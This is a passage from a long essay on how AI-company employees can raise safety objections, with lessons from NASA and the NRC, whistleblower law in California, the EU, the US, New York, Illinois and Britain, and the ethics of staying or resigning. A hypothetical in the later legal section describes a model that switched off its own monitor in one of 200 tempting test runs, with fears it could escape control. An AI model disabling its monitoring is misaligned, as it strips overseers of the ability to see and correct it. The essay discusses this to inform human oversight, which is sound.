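
In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the problem to 1981, when engineers first found O-ring damage that the design wasn't supposed to allow. They analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin and flew again. Each time they found somewhat worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, damage that would have shocked the original designers had become an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that the people who accepted it had followed their procedures and documented their reasons, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule.

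### What NASA changed

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. The investigators recommended that NASA give control over technical requirements to engineers who didn't answer to the shuttle programme for their schedules or budgets.

NASA now separates the authority to run a programme from what it calls technical authority. Specialists in engineering, safety and health have their own reporting lines and funding. A project manager who wants to waive a technical requirement needs the agreement of the specialist responsible for it. Someone who strongly disagrees with a decision can also file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next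 level of management. The dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator.

A manager can continue the work before the dispute is resolved, but must tell the next level up that the project is proceeding at risk. Under this rule, the officials who launched *Challenger* should have heard about the engineers' objection before deciding, though they might still have launched.

### What AI companies could copy

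The easiest practice to copy is the NRC's signature block. An AI company could ask the people who ran each important test to sign the report or record a non-concurrence, and require a more senior person to answer any objection in writing before release. This would help with the kind of complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI handle worst, where everyone followed the rules but the conclusion is still wrong. It would also add little work if objections were as rare as they are at the NRC, where staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less.

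A separate technical authority would be a bigger change. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares the final decision. A company copying NASA would have to give the people who judge its tests their own budget and a veto over waivers of required tests. Anxious reviewers could use the veto too often, but NASA limits this risk by letting managers appeal to someone who can overrule both sides.

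Companies would also have to teach staff how the procedures work. AIWI has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) reports scores of zero for all eight companies on both comprehensive training and regular outside audits of the reporting system.

Some of the older experience applies less well to AI companies. The NRC doesn't earn money from the reactors it approves, so its managers have less reason than an AI company's to want an objection to fail. It also publishes summaries of its decisions on Differing Professional Opinions, whereas an AI company might have to keep an objection about pathogens secret. Even 11 business days is a long time when a company is days from releasing a model.

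Standards can slip more easily in AI evaluation than in the shuttle programme, because engineers could measure a damaged O-ring, while AI evaluators often disagree about what a test score means. Anthropic published plausible reasons when it changed some of the rules it had fallen short of. But the shuttle engineers had documented their reasons too, so openness alone may not prevent the kind of drift Vaughan described. An employee worried about drift should compare today's standard with the original one and ask whether people would have accepted the whole change in a single step.

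### An evaluator who distrusts a test

Suppose an evaluator at Anthropic learns on Monday that the company will release a new model on Friday. The case for release rests partly on a test of 50 tasks in planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The model completed 16 of them, or 32%, and the testing team investigates further only if the score reaches 60%. The evaluator notices that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task and no search engine, whereas a real attacker would have a search engine and could try more than once.

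She repeats the test with a search engine and five attempts per task, and the model completes 29 of the 50 tasks, or 58%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the model could easily be above the level that calls for investigation. But counting the best of five attempts overstates how useful the model would be to an attacker, who would have to recognise which attempt was right.

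She should put both points in her write-up, along with the original instructions, the sentences in the draft analysis that rely on the test, and the results of both tests for all 50 tasks, including those where the new conditions made no difference. Thiokol's engineers weakened their case by leaving out the uneventful flights. She should also leave the material on the company's systems, because taking it home could break her contract and distract everyone from the test.

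On Monday afternoon she sends this to the person who ran the test and asks for an independent repeat. She may find that a harder test, which she hasn't seen, already covers the gap, in which case she can stop.

If the team says only that there is no time, she should write to the Responsible Scaling Officer on Tuesday. The release falls between two Risk Reports, and Anthropic's framework has no staff comment stage for such releases, so she has to raise the matter herself. She should ask for a written reply before Friday on whether the company accepts her result and, if so, what other evidence shows that the release is safe. An NRC employee who objected to a draft would be entitled to a written response, but she depends on the officer's good sense to get one.

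She has grounds for a noncompliance report only if someone has broken the framework. For example, the draft analysis might claim that testers gave the model every advantage an attacker would have, although they know they didn't. In that case, she should send a formal report to the executive who doesn't answer to the officer, since the officer has to approve the release. If the draft describes the test accurately but puts too much weight on it, a noncompliance report would probably fail and use up time she needs for the argument about evidence.

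At OpenAI she could raise the same problem as an AI safety concern, because the policy lists gaps in testing as an example of one. She should ask Compliance to take it to the Safety Advisory Group before Friday and say why the date matters, since OpenAI sets no deadline for these reviews.

How soon she may refuse depends on the task. If her manager asks her to sign a statement that the test was adequate, she can refuse immediately, whatever she thinks of the model, because she would be vouching for a claim she believes is false. McDonald was in much the same position at the launch site.

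Refusing to help prepare the release needs more justification. She should first have told the people who can stop it and given them a reasonable chance to respond. If nobody has dealt with her result by Thursday night, refusal is justified, because the possible harm is severe and a short delay would probably do little harm. She doesn't need to be sure that the model is dangerous. A colleague can take over her work within hours, so she isn't deciding the matter for everyone, and the unilateralist's curse, which affects people who act alone, is much weaker here. Being easy to replace also means that her refusal may only lead a manager to ask why she refused.

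If the officer has read her evidence and given a serious answer, and she still disagrees, she can ask to work on something else. But she can no longer say she is refusing in order to get the evidence considered, and she should accept that the company may go ahead without her. She should not lock colleagues out of the release system or change the test scores. Either would mean she alone decided on the release, and changing the scores would also destroy the evidence others need to check her judgement.

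If Anthropic releases the model on Friday, she will have another chance to raise her concern within about six months. The next Risk Report has to cover every publicly released model, and she can comment on the draft. By then she may also know whether anyone has used the model in the way she feared.

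## Reporting outside the company

An employee who has tried every internal procedure and still believes her company is making a dangerous mistake may consider telling a regulator, a politician or a journalist. If her report counts as a protected disclosure, the law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. Whether it counts depends on where she works, what her job is, what harm she fears and whom she tells.

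### California

Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, so California's SB 53 is the most important law for their staff. It lets any employee report a violation of its rules, including a large developer's failure to follow the safety framework it must publish. Only "covered employees" may also report a danger that breaks no law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the act, defines them as employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by a stolen model or by one that has escaped control.

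SB 53's whistleblower protections almost certainly cover an employee who tests models' skill with pathogens, but a security engineer can't be sure of being covered. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading could include everyone who helps protect model weights, while a narrow reading could include only part of the safety team. Neither reading covers contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

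A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if she turns out to be wrong. But the act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also evade control, give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, so a cyberattack directed by a person doesn't count, however large it is.

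An employee covered by the act may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The act doesn't define "federal authority", so the term may exclude members of Congress. It also doesn't expressly protect employees who tell the public, even when the danger is imminent.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made a report every month and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The monthly update goes further than Anthropic's framework or OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns, neither of which sets a deadline. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause. An engineer with an honest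 hunch could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the act if her managers identified and demoted her.

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so a lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent.

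The rule about proof could decide many cases, because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 might not have helped her either way, because harm to children from a chatbot would seldom meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

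### The European Union

The AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports that someone has broken the act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* sets out. The directive's protection against retaliation has covered these reports since 2 August 2026. It extends to employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of a report. To be protected, the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach.

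An employee can go straight to the authorities or report internally first. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer later punishes the employee, it must prove it had a good reason unconnected with the report.

The directive also protects an employee who goes public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

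The EU's AI Office runs a reporting tool for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office has two other complaint channels, but only this one accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

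An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but she would be relying on the office to keep her name secret. AIWI points out that the directive's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts come under EU law.

### The proposed federal law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill with support from both parties, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law involving AI. It would also protect reports of a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager.

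The bill also covers any security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. Under that wording, an Anthropic employee worried about theft by a cloud provider's staff would only need a reasonable belief that the weights were exposed. She wouldn't have to settle whether the company's framework excludes those staff.

The bill doesn't require companies to set up an internal channel. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if she had no decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

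The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. But Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July to protest the war with Iran, and the Senate had made no progress on it by October, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports. If Congress doesn't pass the protections before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

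### New York, Illinois and Britain

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the state's general labour law is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers employees and individual contractors in any job who reasonably believe that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A threat to one person can be enough. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the practice. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body.

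Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has used similar wording since January 2025 and requires only a good-faith belief, so employees there don't have to depend on the state's new AI law, SB 315.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. The law overrides any contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, but it covers disclosures to the press only under strict conditions.

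### A lawful project that seems too dangerous

The hardest case for whistleblower law is when an employee thinks a project is too dangerous, although it breaks no law and follows the company's framework. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law. At that time, a company might have broken no law even by releasing a model in violation of its own safety policy. SB 53 has since dealt with part of that problem, but a framework can still be bad even if the company follows it fully.

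A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco builds the software that monitors a new model. Her company plans to let the model run much of the company's AI research with little supervision. In tests designed to tempt it, the model switched off its monitor in one of 200 long runs. The company doesn't have to report this under SB 53, which excludes deception in tests designed to produce it. The executives consider the result, follow the company's safety framework and decide to proceed. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will escape control within a year and kill thousands of people.

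| Law | What her report must concern | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Probably, if she tells the attorney general |
| New York labour law | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Probably, if she worked in New York |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Probably, if she worked in Illinois |
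| EU directive | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Possibly, if EU law governed her contract |
| British law | A likely danger to someone's health or safety | Doubtful, because 5% may not count as "likely" |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | A failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Unclear |

The engineer's case under SB 53 is fairly strong because her job is to manage this risk and the act lists escape from control. The act would not protect an accountant at the same company who saw the same result. It also would not protect the engineer if she feared that criminals would use the model for hacking, because a person would then be directing the attack.

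It is uncertain whether 5% is a "substantial" danger. Federal courts already apply nearly the same phrase to government employees, and they consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep people safe, and won it back in 2011. Her case is encouraging for the engineer because it also involved a lawful decision that she thought was dangerous. But traffic accidents and crime are much easier to predict than the behaviour of a new model.

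The EU directive seems less helpful because it applies only to reports of breaches. But the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer in Paris could argue that an inadequate monitor is a breach. Under Grassley's bill, the company would probably reply that following its framework was an appropriate response to the danger. An engineer would then have to show that she could reasonably disagree, and METR's criticisms of past assessments suggest that a careful expert sometimes could reasonably do so.

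Even if California law protected her, her report might achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

An employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast is in an even weaker position, because she would struggle to show a specific danger. She can campaign for new legislation without relying on whistleblower law, as long as she reveals no secrets, but that law probably wouldn't protect her job if her employer disliked the campaign.

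### Contracts and the Right to Warn

Confidentiality agreements are normal at AI companies, and many of the secrets they cover deserve protection. A non-disparagement agreement is different because it can forbid criticism based entirely on public information. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

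Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's departure papers, which put nearly $2 million at risk. After this was reported, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. It removed the clause against criticising the company from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

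Anthropic admitted that month that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 it added to its framework a commitment not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising such concerns publicly.

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

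1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money people had already earned.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

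OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted the first request in "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", to stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risk. The second request was for an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. SB 53 grants part of this, but it requires an anonymous channel only to the company itself. The third, a culture of open criticism, depends mostly on how managers behave. The fourth, protection for staff who publicly disclose confidential information about risks, is the most controversial, and the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. EU law comes closest to granting this protection.

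Companies can still sue over leaked secrets, but the law limits what their contracts can prohibit. SB 53 forbids agreements that prevent the disclosures it protects. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer who fears a lawful project can't safely rely on that immunity, although SB 53 should stop her contract from blocking a report to the attorney general. She should see a lawyer before she sends anyone a document.

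### When disclosure is right

The philosopher Richard De George, in *Business Ethics* (1982), gave the best-known account of when employees may blow the whistle. He thought they may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their immediate superior, and they have exhausted the internal procedures, going as far as the board if necessary. They must go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary changes, with a chance of success that is worth the risk to themselves.

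Michael Davis argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account doesn't fit real whistleblowers. It treats them like passers-by who should rescue a stranger if they can do so with little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often suffer terribly for reporting. Many reveal wrongs that threaten nobody's safety, and few succeed in preventing harm. Roger Boisjoly told the presidential commission about Thiokol's meeting only after *Challenger* had broken apart, too late to save the crew.

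Davis thought Boisjoly's duty came from his connection to the wrong. On Davis's theory, people must reveal what they learned through their work for an organisation if they belong to it voluntarily and believe, correctly and with justification, that it is legitimate but engaged in serious moral wrongdoing, and that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak.

Suppose the engineer with the faulty monitor has already told her manager, the safety officer and the board, and is now considering telling a newspaper about the test. De George would probably let her go public, if a 5% chance of thousands of deaths counts as serious harm, but he wouldn't require it. She can prove from her logs that the model switched off its monitor once in 200 runs, but that may not convince an impartial expert that disaster is likely. She may also doubt that a newspaper story would change the company's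 plans.

For Davis, the main question is whether the company is doing something seriously wrong. If the executives weighed her result honestly and disagreed with her, they may only be mistaken, and she has no duty to expose them. If they hid the result from the people who would bear the risk, she must speak, because the company is using her monitor to make the project look safe. She would have this duty even if she expected nobody to listen, though De George would excuse her in that case.

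The two theories also disagree about the accountant who saw the result by chance. De George would apply the same conditions to the accountant as to the engineer. Davis would probably find no duty based on complicity, because the accountant's work has little to do with the monitor. This is hard to accept if the accountant is the only person willing to prevent a catastrophe. An ordinary duty to rescue people could require the accountant to report, but then complicity can't be the only ground for blowing the whistle.

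Davis better explains why the engineer owes the public more than a bystander does. De George is a better guide to whether she should disclose this information now, because he requires her to test her evidence and give the company a chance to respond. She should be free to depart from his order of steps in an emergency, and she shouldn't have to warn executives who would destroy the evidence.

### What disclosure and silence cost

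The engineer's account could do harm even if it is true. If she explains how the model switched off its monitor, someone could use the method against other companies, or a future model could learn it from what she publishes. She can avoid most of this danger by revealing the result without the method, or by giving the details only to a regulator. Dumping documents anonymously would be much harder to justify, because she couldn't control who used them.

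False alarms also do harm. A company may waste weeks answering a mistaken accusation, and officials who have investigated several may take the next one less seriously. A leak would give Anthropic a reason to share its full Risk Reports with fewer employees. Staff who expect their messages to be published may also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave the people who decide on releases with less evidence.

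Silence can be just as bad for candour. OpenAI's non-disparagement terms lasted as long as they did partly because the people who knew about them had agreed not to mention them. If the engineer says nothing, the public can't object to a risk it doesn't know about, and legislators may believe that existing safeguards work. Her silence also suggests to colleagues that nothing is wrong. A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the harm of a leak, so it needs much less justification, but it is only useful if the regulator can understand the evidence and act on it.

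### Retaliation, and how often whistleblowers are right

Estimates of retaliation vary widely with the study's design. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees. About a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

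The first figure includes many minor reports that never became public. The second comes from serious scandals, where the company had the most to lose and a dismissed employee had the most reason to speak. An engineer who tells a newspaper about a dangerous model is more like the people in the second study. Both studies rely heavily on whistleblowers' own accounts of their treatment, and neither compares whistleblowers with similar employees who kept quiet.

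Legal protection often fails in practice. Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, examined more than 700 decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud. In the first three years, employees won only 3.6% of cases at the initial stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some claims were probably weak, but Moberly found that officials often read the law too narrowly. Grassley's bill would use the same complaint procedure and burden of proof. It would let employees go to court after 180 days, which matters if officials handle AI claims the same way.

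Nobody has a reliable figure for how often whistleblowers are right. NAVEX, which runs the reporting platform Anthropic uses, collects results from thousands of organisations. In 2023, the typical organisation confirmed, at least in part, about 45% of the internal complaints it investigated. The unconfirmed complaints were not all false, because some lacked enough evidence and the organisations were judging complaints about themselves. Most of the complaints were about workplace matters such as harassment, not technical dangers.

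Stubben and Welch (2020) used NAVEX data from more than 1,000 listed American companies in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This is evidence against treating a large number of complaints as a sign of a badly run company. It doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may also be more likely to encourage staff to speak up.

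These records are a poor guide to forecasts about AI. An investigator can check whether an accountant invented a sale, but the engineer's estimate of a 5% chance of disaster may have been right even if nothing happens. She should therefore keep her estimate separate from facts that others can verify. The attorney general can find out whether the model switched off its monitor and whether the executives knew, even if no one can say how likely the model is to kill people.

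## Staying, leaving and acting together

An employee who has raised a concern and lost the argument can still resign, but somebody else will then do her job. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In it, George has a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to work to support them, which strains the whole family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague points out that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to a chemist with no scruples, who will probably pursue the research more eagerly.

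A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted that this was right and was sure it wasn't obviously right. He objected that utilitarians make George as responsible for what the keener chemist would do as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. If he has to drop it whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would have better results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams considered an attack on George's integrity.

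Consequentialists reply that the people the weapons would kill have more at stake than George does. They can add that he hates the weapons because of what they do to people, so slowing the research from inside the laboratory would serve his convictions. Or they can accept that he should refuse, but for different reasons. George might be so miserable that he did the job badly and lost it, or he might get used to the work and become as keen as his rival. These replies make it hard for George to settle the matter by his conscience alone. But the colleague's argument would excuse almost any work as long as somebody worse was waiting to do it.

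Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that former colleagues felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and perhaps take part in enormous harm. He decided to join METR, where he could help outsiders check what the companies were doing.

### The arithmetic of replaceability

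An employee who says that someone worse would take her place is making the personal version of a company's argument about marginal risk. She compares the risk if she stays with the risk if her likely replacement does the job. She also has to consider whether she speeds up AI development, and what she could do if she left. Staying lowers the overall risk only if

R > A + W + E

R is how much she lowers the risk by doing the job better than her replacement would. A is the risk she adds if her work speeds up AI development more than the replacement's would. W is how much a public warning would lower the risk if she resigned, and E is how much her next job would lower it.

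Suppose a researcher who tests AI models for hidden aims is deciding whether to resign. The numbers here are invented. If her replacement ran the tests, the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years would be 0.05 percentage points higher. But she also brings forward the arrival of powerful AI by one day more than her replacement would. Each month sooner adds 0.3 points to the risk, because people have less time to make AI safe, so one day adds 0.01 points. Resigning publicly would have a 1 in 500 chance of prompting a law that lowered the risk by 5 points, an expected reduction of 0.01 points. Her next job, at a non-profit, would lower the risk by another 0.02 points.

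| Effect on the risk, in percentage points | If she speeds up AI by one day | If she speeds up AI by three days |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the job better (R) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Speeding up AI (A) | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Giving no public warning (W) | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Not doing the other job (E) | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Total effect of staying | −0.01 | +0.01 |

She should stay in the first case and leave in the second, but nobody could measure whether one researcher had brought powerful AI forward by one day or by three. The difference matters because, if the catastrophe killed everyone alive, 0.01 percentage points of risk would amount to about 800,000 lives on average. An employee who does this sum and finds that she should stay in her job has learned very little, especially if she chose the numbers herself.

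The effect of an employee's leaving also depends on her job. If a company can't replace a safety researcher, her tests may not get done. If it can't replace someone who makes models more capable, development slows down, which is what a worried employee would want. So the case for staying is stronger on a safety team than on the team that trains the next model. But safety work can also speed up development, because customers will pay more for a model that behaves reliably.

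### The case for leaving

Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024 had the clearest results. According to El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*, he had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would behave responsibly as they approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. His refusal to sign the company's departure papers helped to free other former employees to criticise it, but didn't change how the company built its models.

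Jan Leike resigned a month later. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, and he said that safety had lost out to eye-catching products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team, and before the end of May its board set up the Safety and Security Committee. The departures may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI may also have had other reasons, as it had recently begun training its next leading model. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, so his experience in safety research stayed in the industry.

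Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned on 9 February 2026. "The world is in peril," he wrote in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. He also described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, but gave no concrete examples. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause about two weeks later. Outsiders can't tell whether Sharma had that in mind, and there is no sign that his departure changed the company's plans. Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI, the same week as Sharma's, was easier to evaluate because she objected specifically to the company's interest in selling advertising in ChatGPT.

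David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in autumn 2026 is harder for the company to dismiss because he had helped draft its *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also thought that companies should not build significantly more capable models until new science let them be confident that those models would behave safely when nobody was watching.

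OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had done with Astra in August. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and its monitoring of models in training, but it may have planned both before Robinson left. His main complaint was about the company's culture, so a noncompliance report would not have helped him much. He admitted that resigning from OpenAI with a public warning had become "something of a cliché". Each new warning probably gets less attention than the last, unless it contains new evidence.

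In October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for many more departures. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he recalls that he ignored colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He accepts that employees have good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and he rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse. He doesn't expect governments to pass adequate laws in time.

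People who leave could also join LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This makes him a recruiter as well as a witness, but it also makes his proposal more practical. Someone who joined LawZero would still be working on the problem, so E in the formula could be large. It would be much smaller for someone who left the field, or who did the same work at a rival.

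### The case for staying or joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had considered most of these arguments a year earlier, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, to help Anthropic write the document setting out Claude's character and values. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in such a disaster. He says no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone. In his view, the benefits of superintelligence don't justify building it with present knowledge, and the only viable excuse is that someone else would build it anyway.

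He joined because he thought working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thought, with some doubt, that Anthropic did more good than harm. It can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he recognised that if the company didn't exist, its staff would be doing something else, and some of them might be doing more for safety. He was also wary of relying on Anthropic to do good things that would cripple its business.

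Carlsmith didn't think his decision depended on whether Anthropic was good for the world. A person who joins a harmful institution will usually strengthen whatever it does, but some jobs counteract the harm. He thought several safety researchers he knew had such jobs, including Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic despite putting the risk of extinction above 10%. This is a reasonable defence of particular jobs, but it would not justify staying in one whose main effect was to make models more capable, even if the employee was very worried.

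He also worried that taking the job would look like an endorsement, which is partly why he published his disagreements with the company. He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and he said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing as he wanted. An employee who is honest in public about her doubts can give some of the warning that would otherwise require her to resign, which makes W smaller and strengthens the case for staying.

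Others think too many safety researchers have made the same choice. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that gaining influence with the companies and putting pressure on them from outside are both useful, but that money and status draw people towards the first. For example, junior researchers avoid criticising companies they hope to join, and the field's largest funder has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. If Douglas is right, another critic outside the companies may do more good than another ally inside, even though each person who joins has a plausible reason.

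### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how departures can make an organisation worse. People who are unhappy with it can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Hirschman had seen Nigeria's railways remain inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most effectively, switched to lorries. The government covered the railway's losses, so its managers had little reason to improve.

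AI companies could lose their best critics in the same way. The people who resign over safety tend to be those who understand the risks and are willing to say so. If they all leave, the company may find it easier to approve its next release because fewer people will question the evidence. But managers also have more reason to listen to a researcher who might leave than to one who will put up with anything. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit and keep the people they need.

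Hirschman, writing during the Vietnam War, also noticed that American officials who opposed it rarely resigned in protest. As the policy got worse, they became more convinced that they had to stay to prevent something worse still. They couldn't escape the policy by leaving, either, because they would still live in the country fighting the war. AI researchers are in a similar position. A catastrophe would affect them wherever they worked, and every sign of danger could persuade them that it was more important to stay.

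One protection against this is to decide in advance what would justify leaving. Holden Karnofsky described his own condition in an interview that a reader quotes below Carlsmith's essay. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in developing it. If its aims were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could achieve. A tester might choose a more ordinary condition, such as the company twice releasing a model without answering her written objection. She should tell a friend outside the industry what her condition is, so that it is harder to revise when it is about to apply.

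### Shares and salaries

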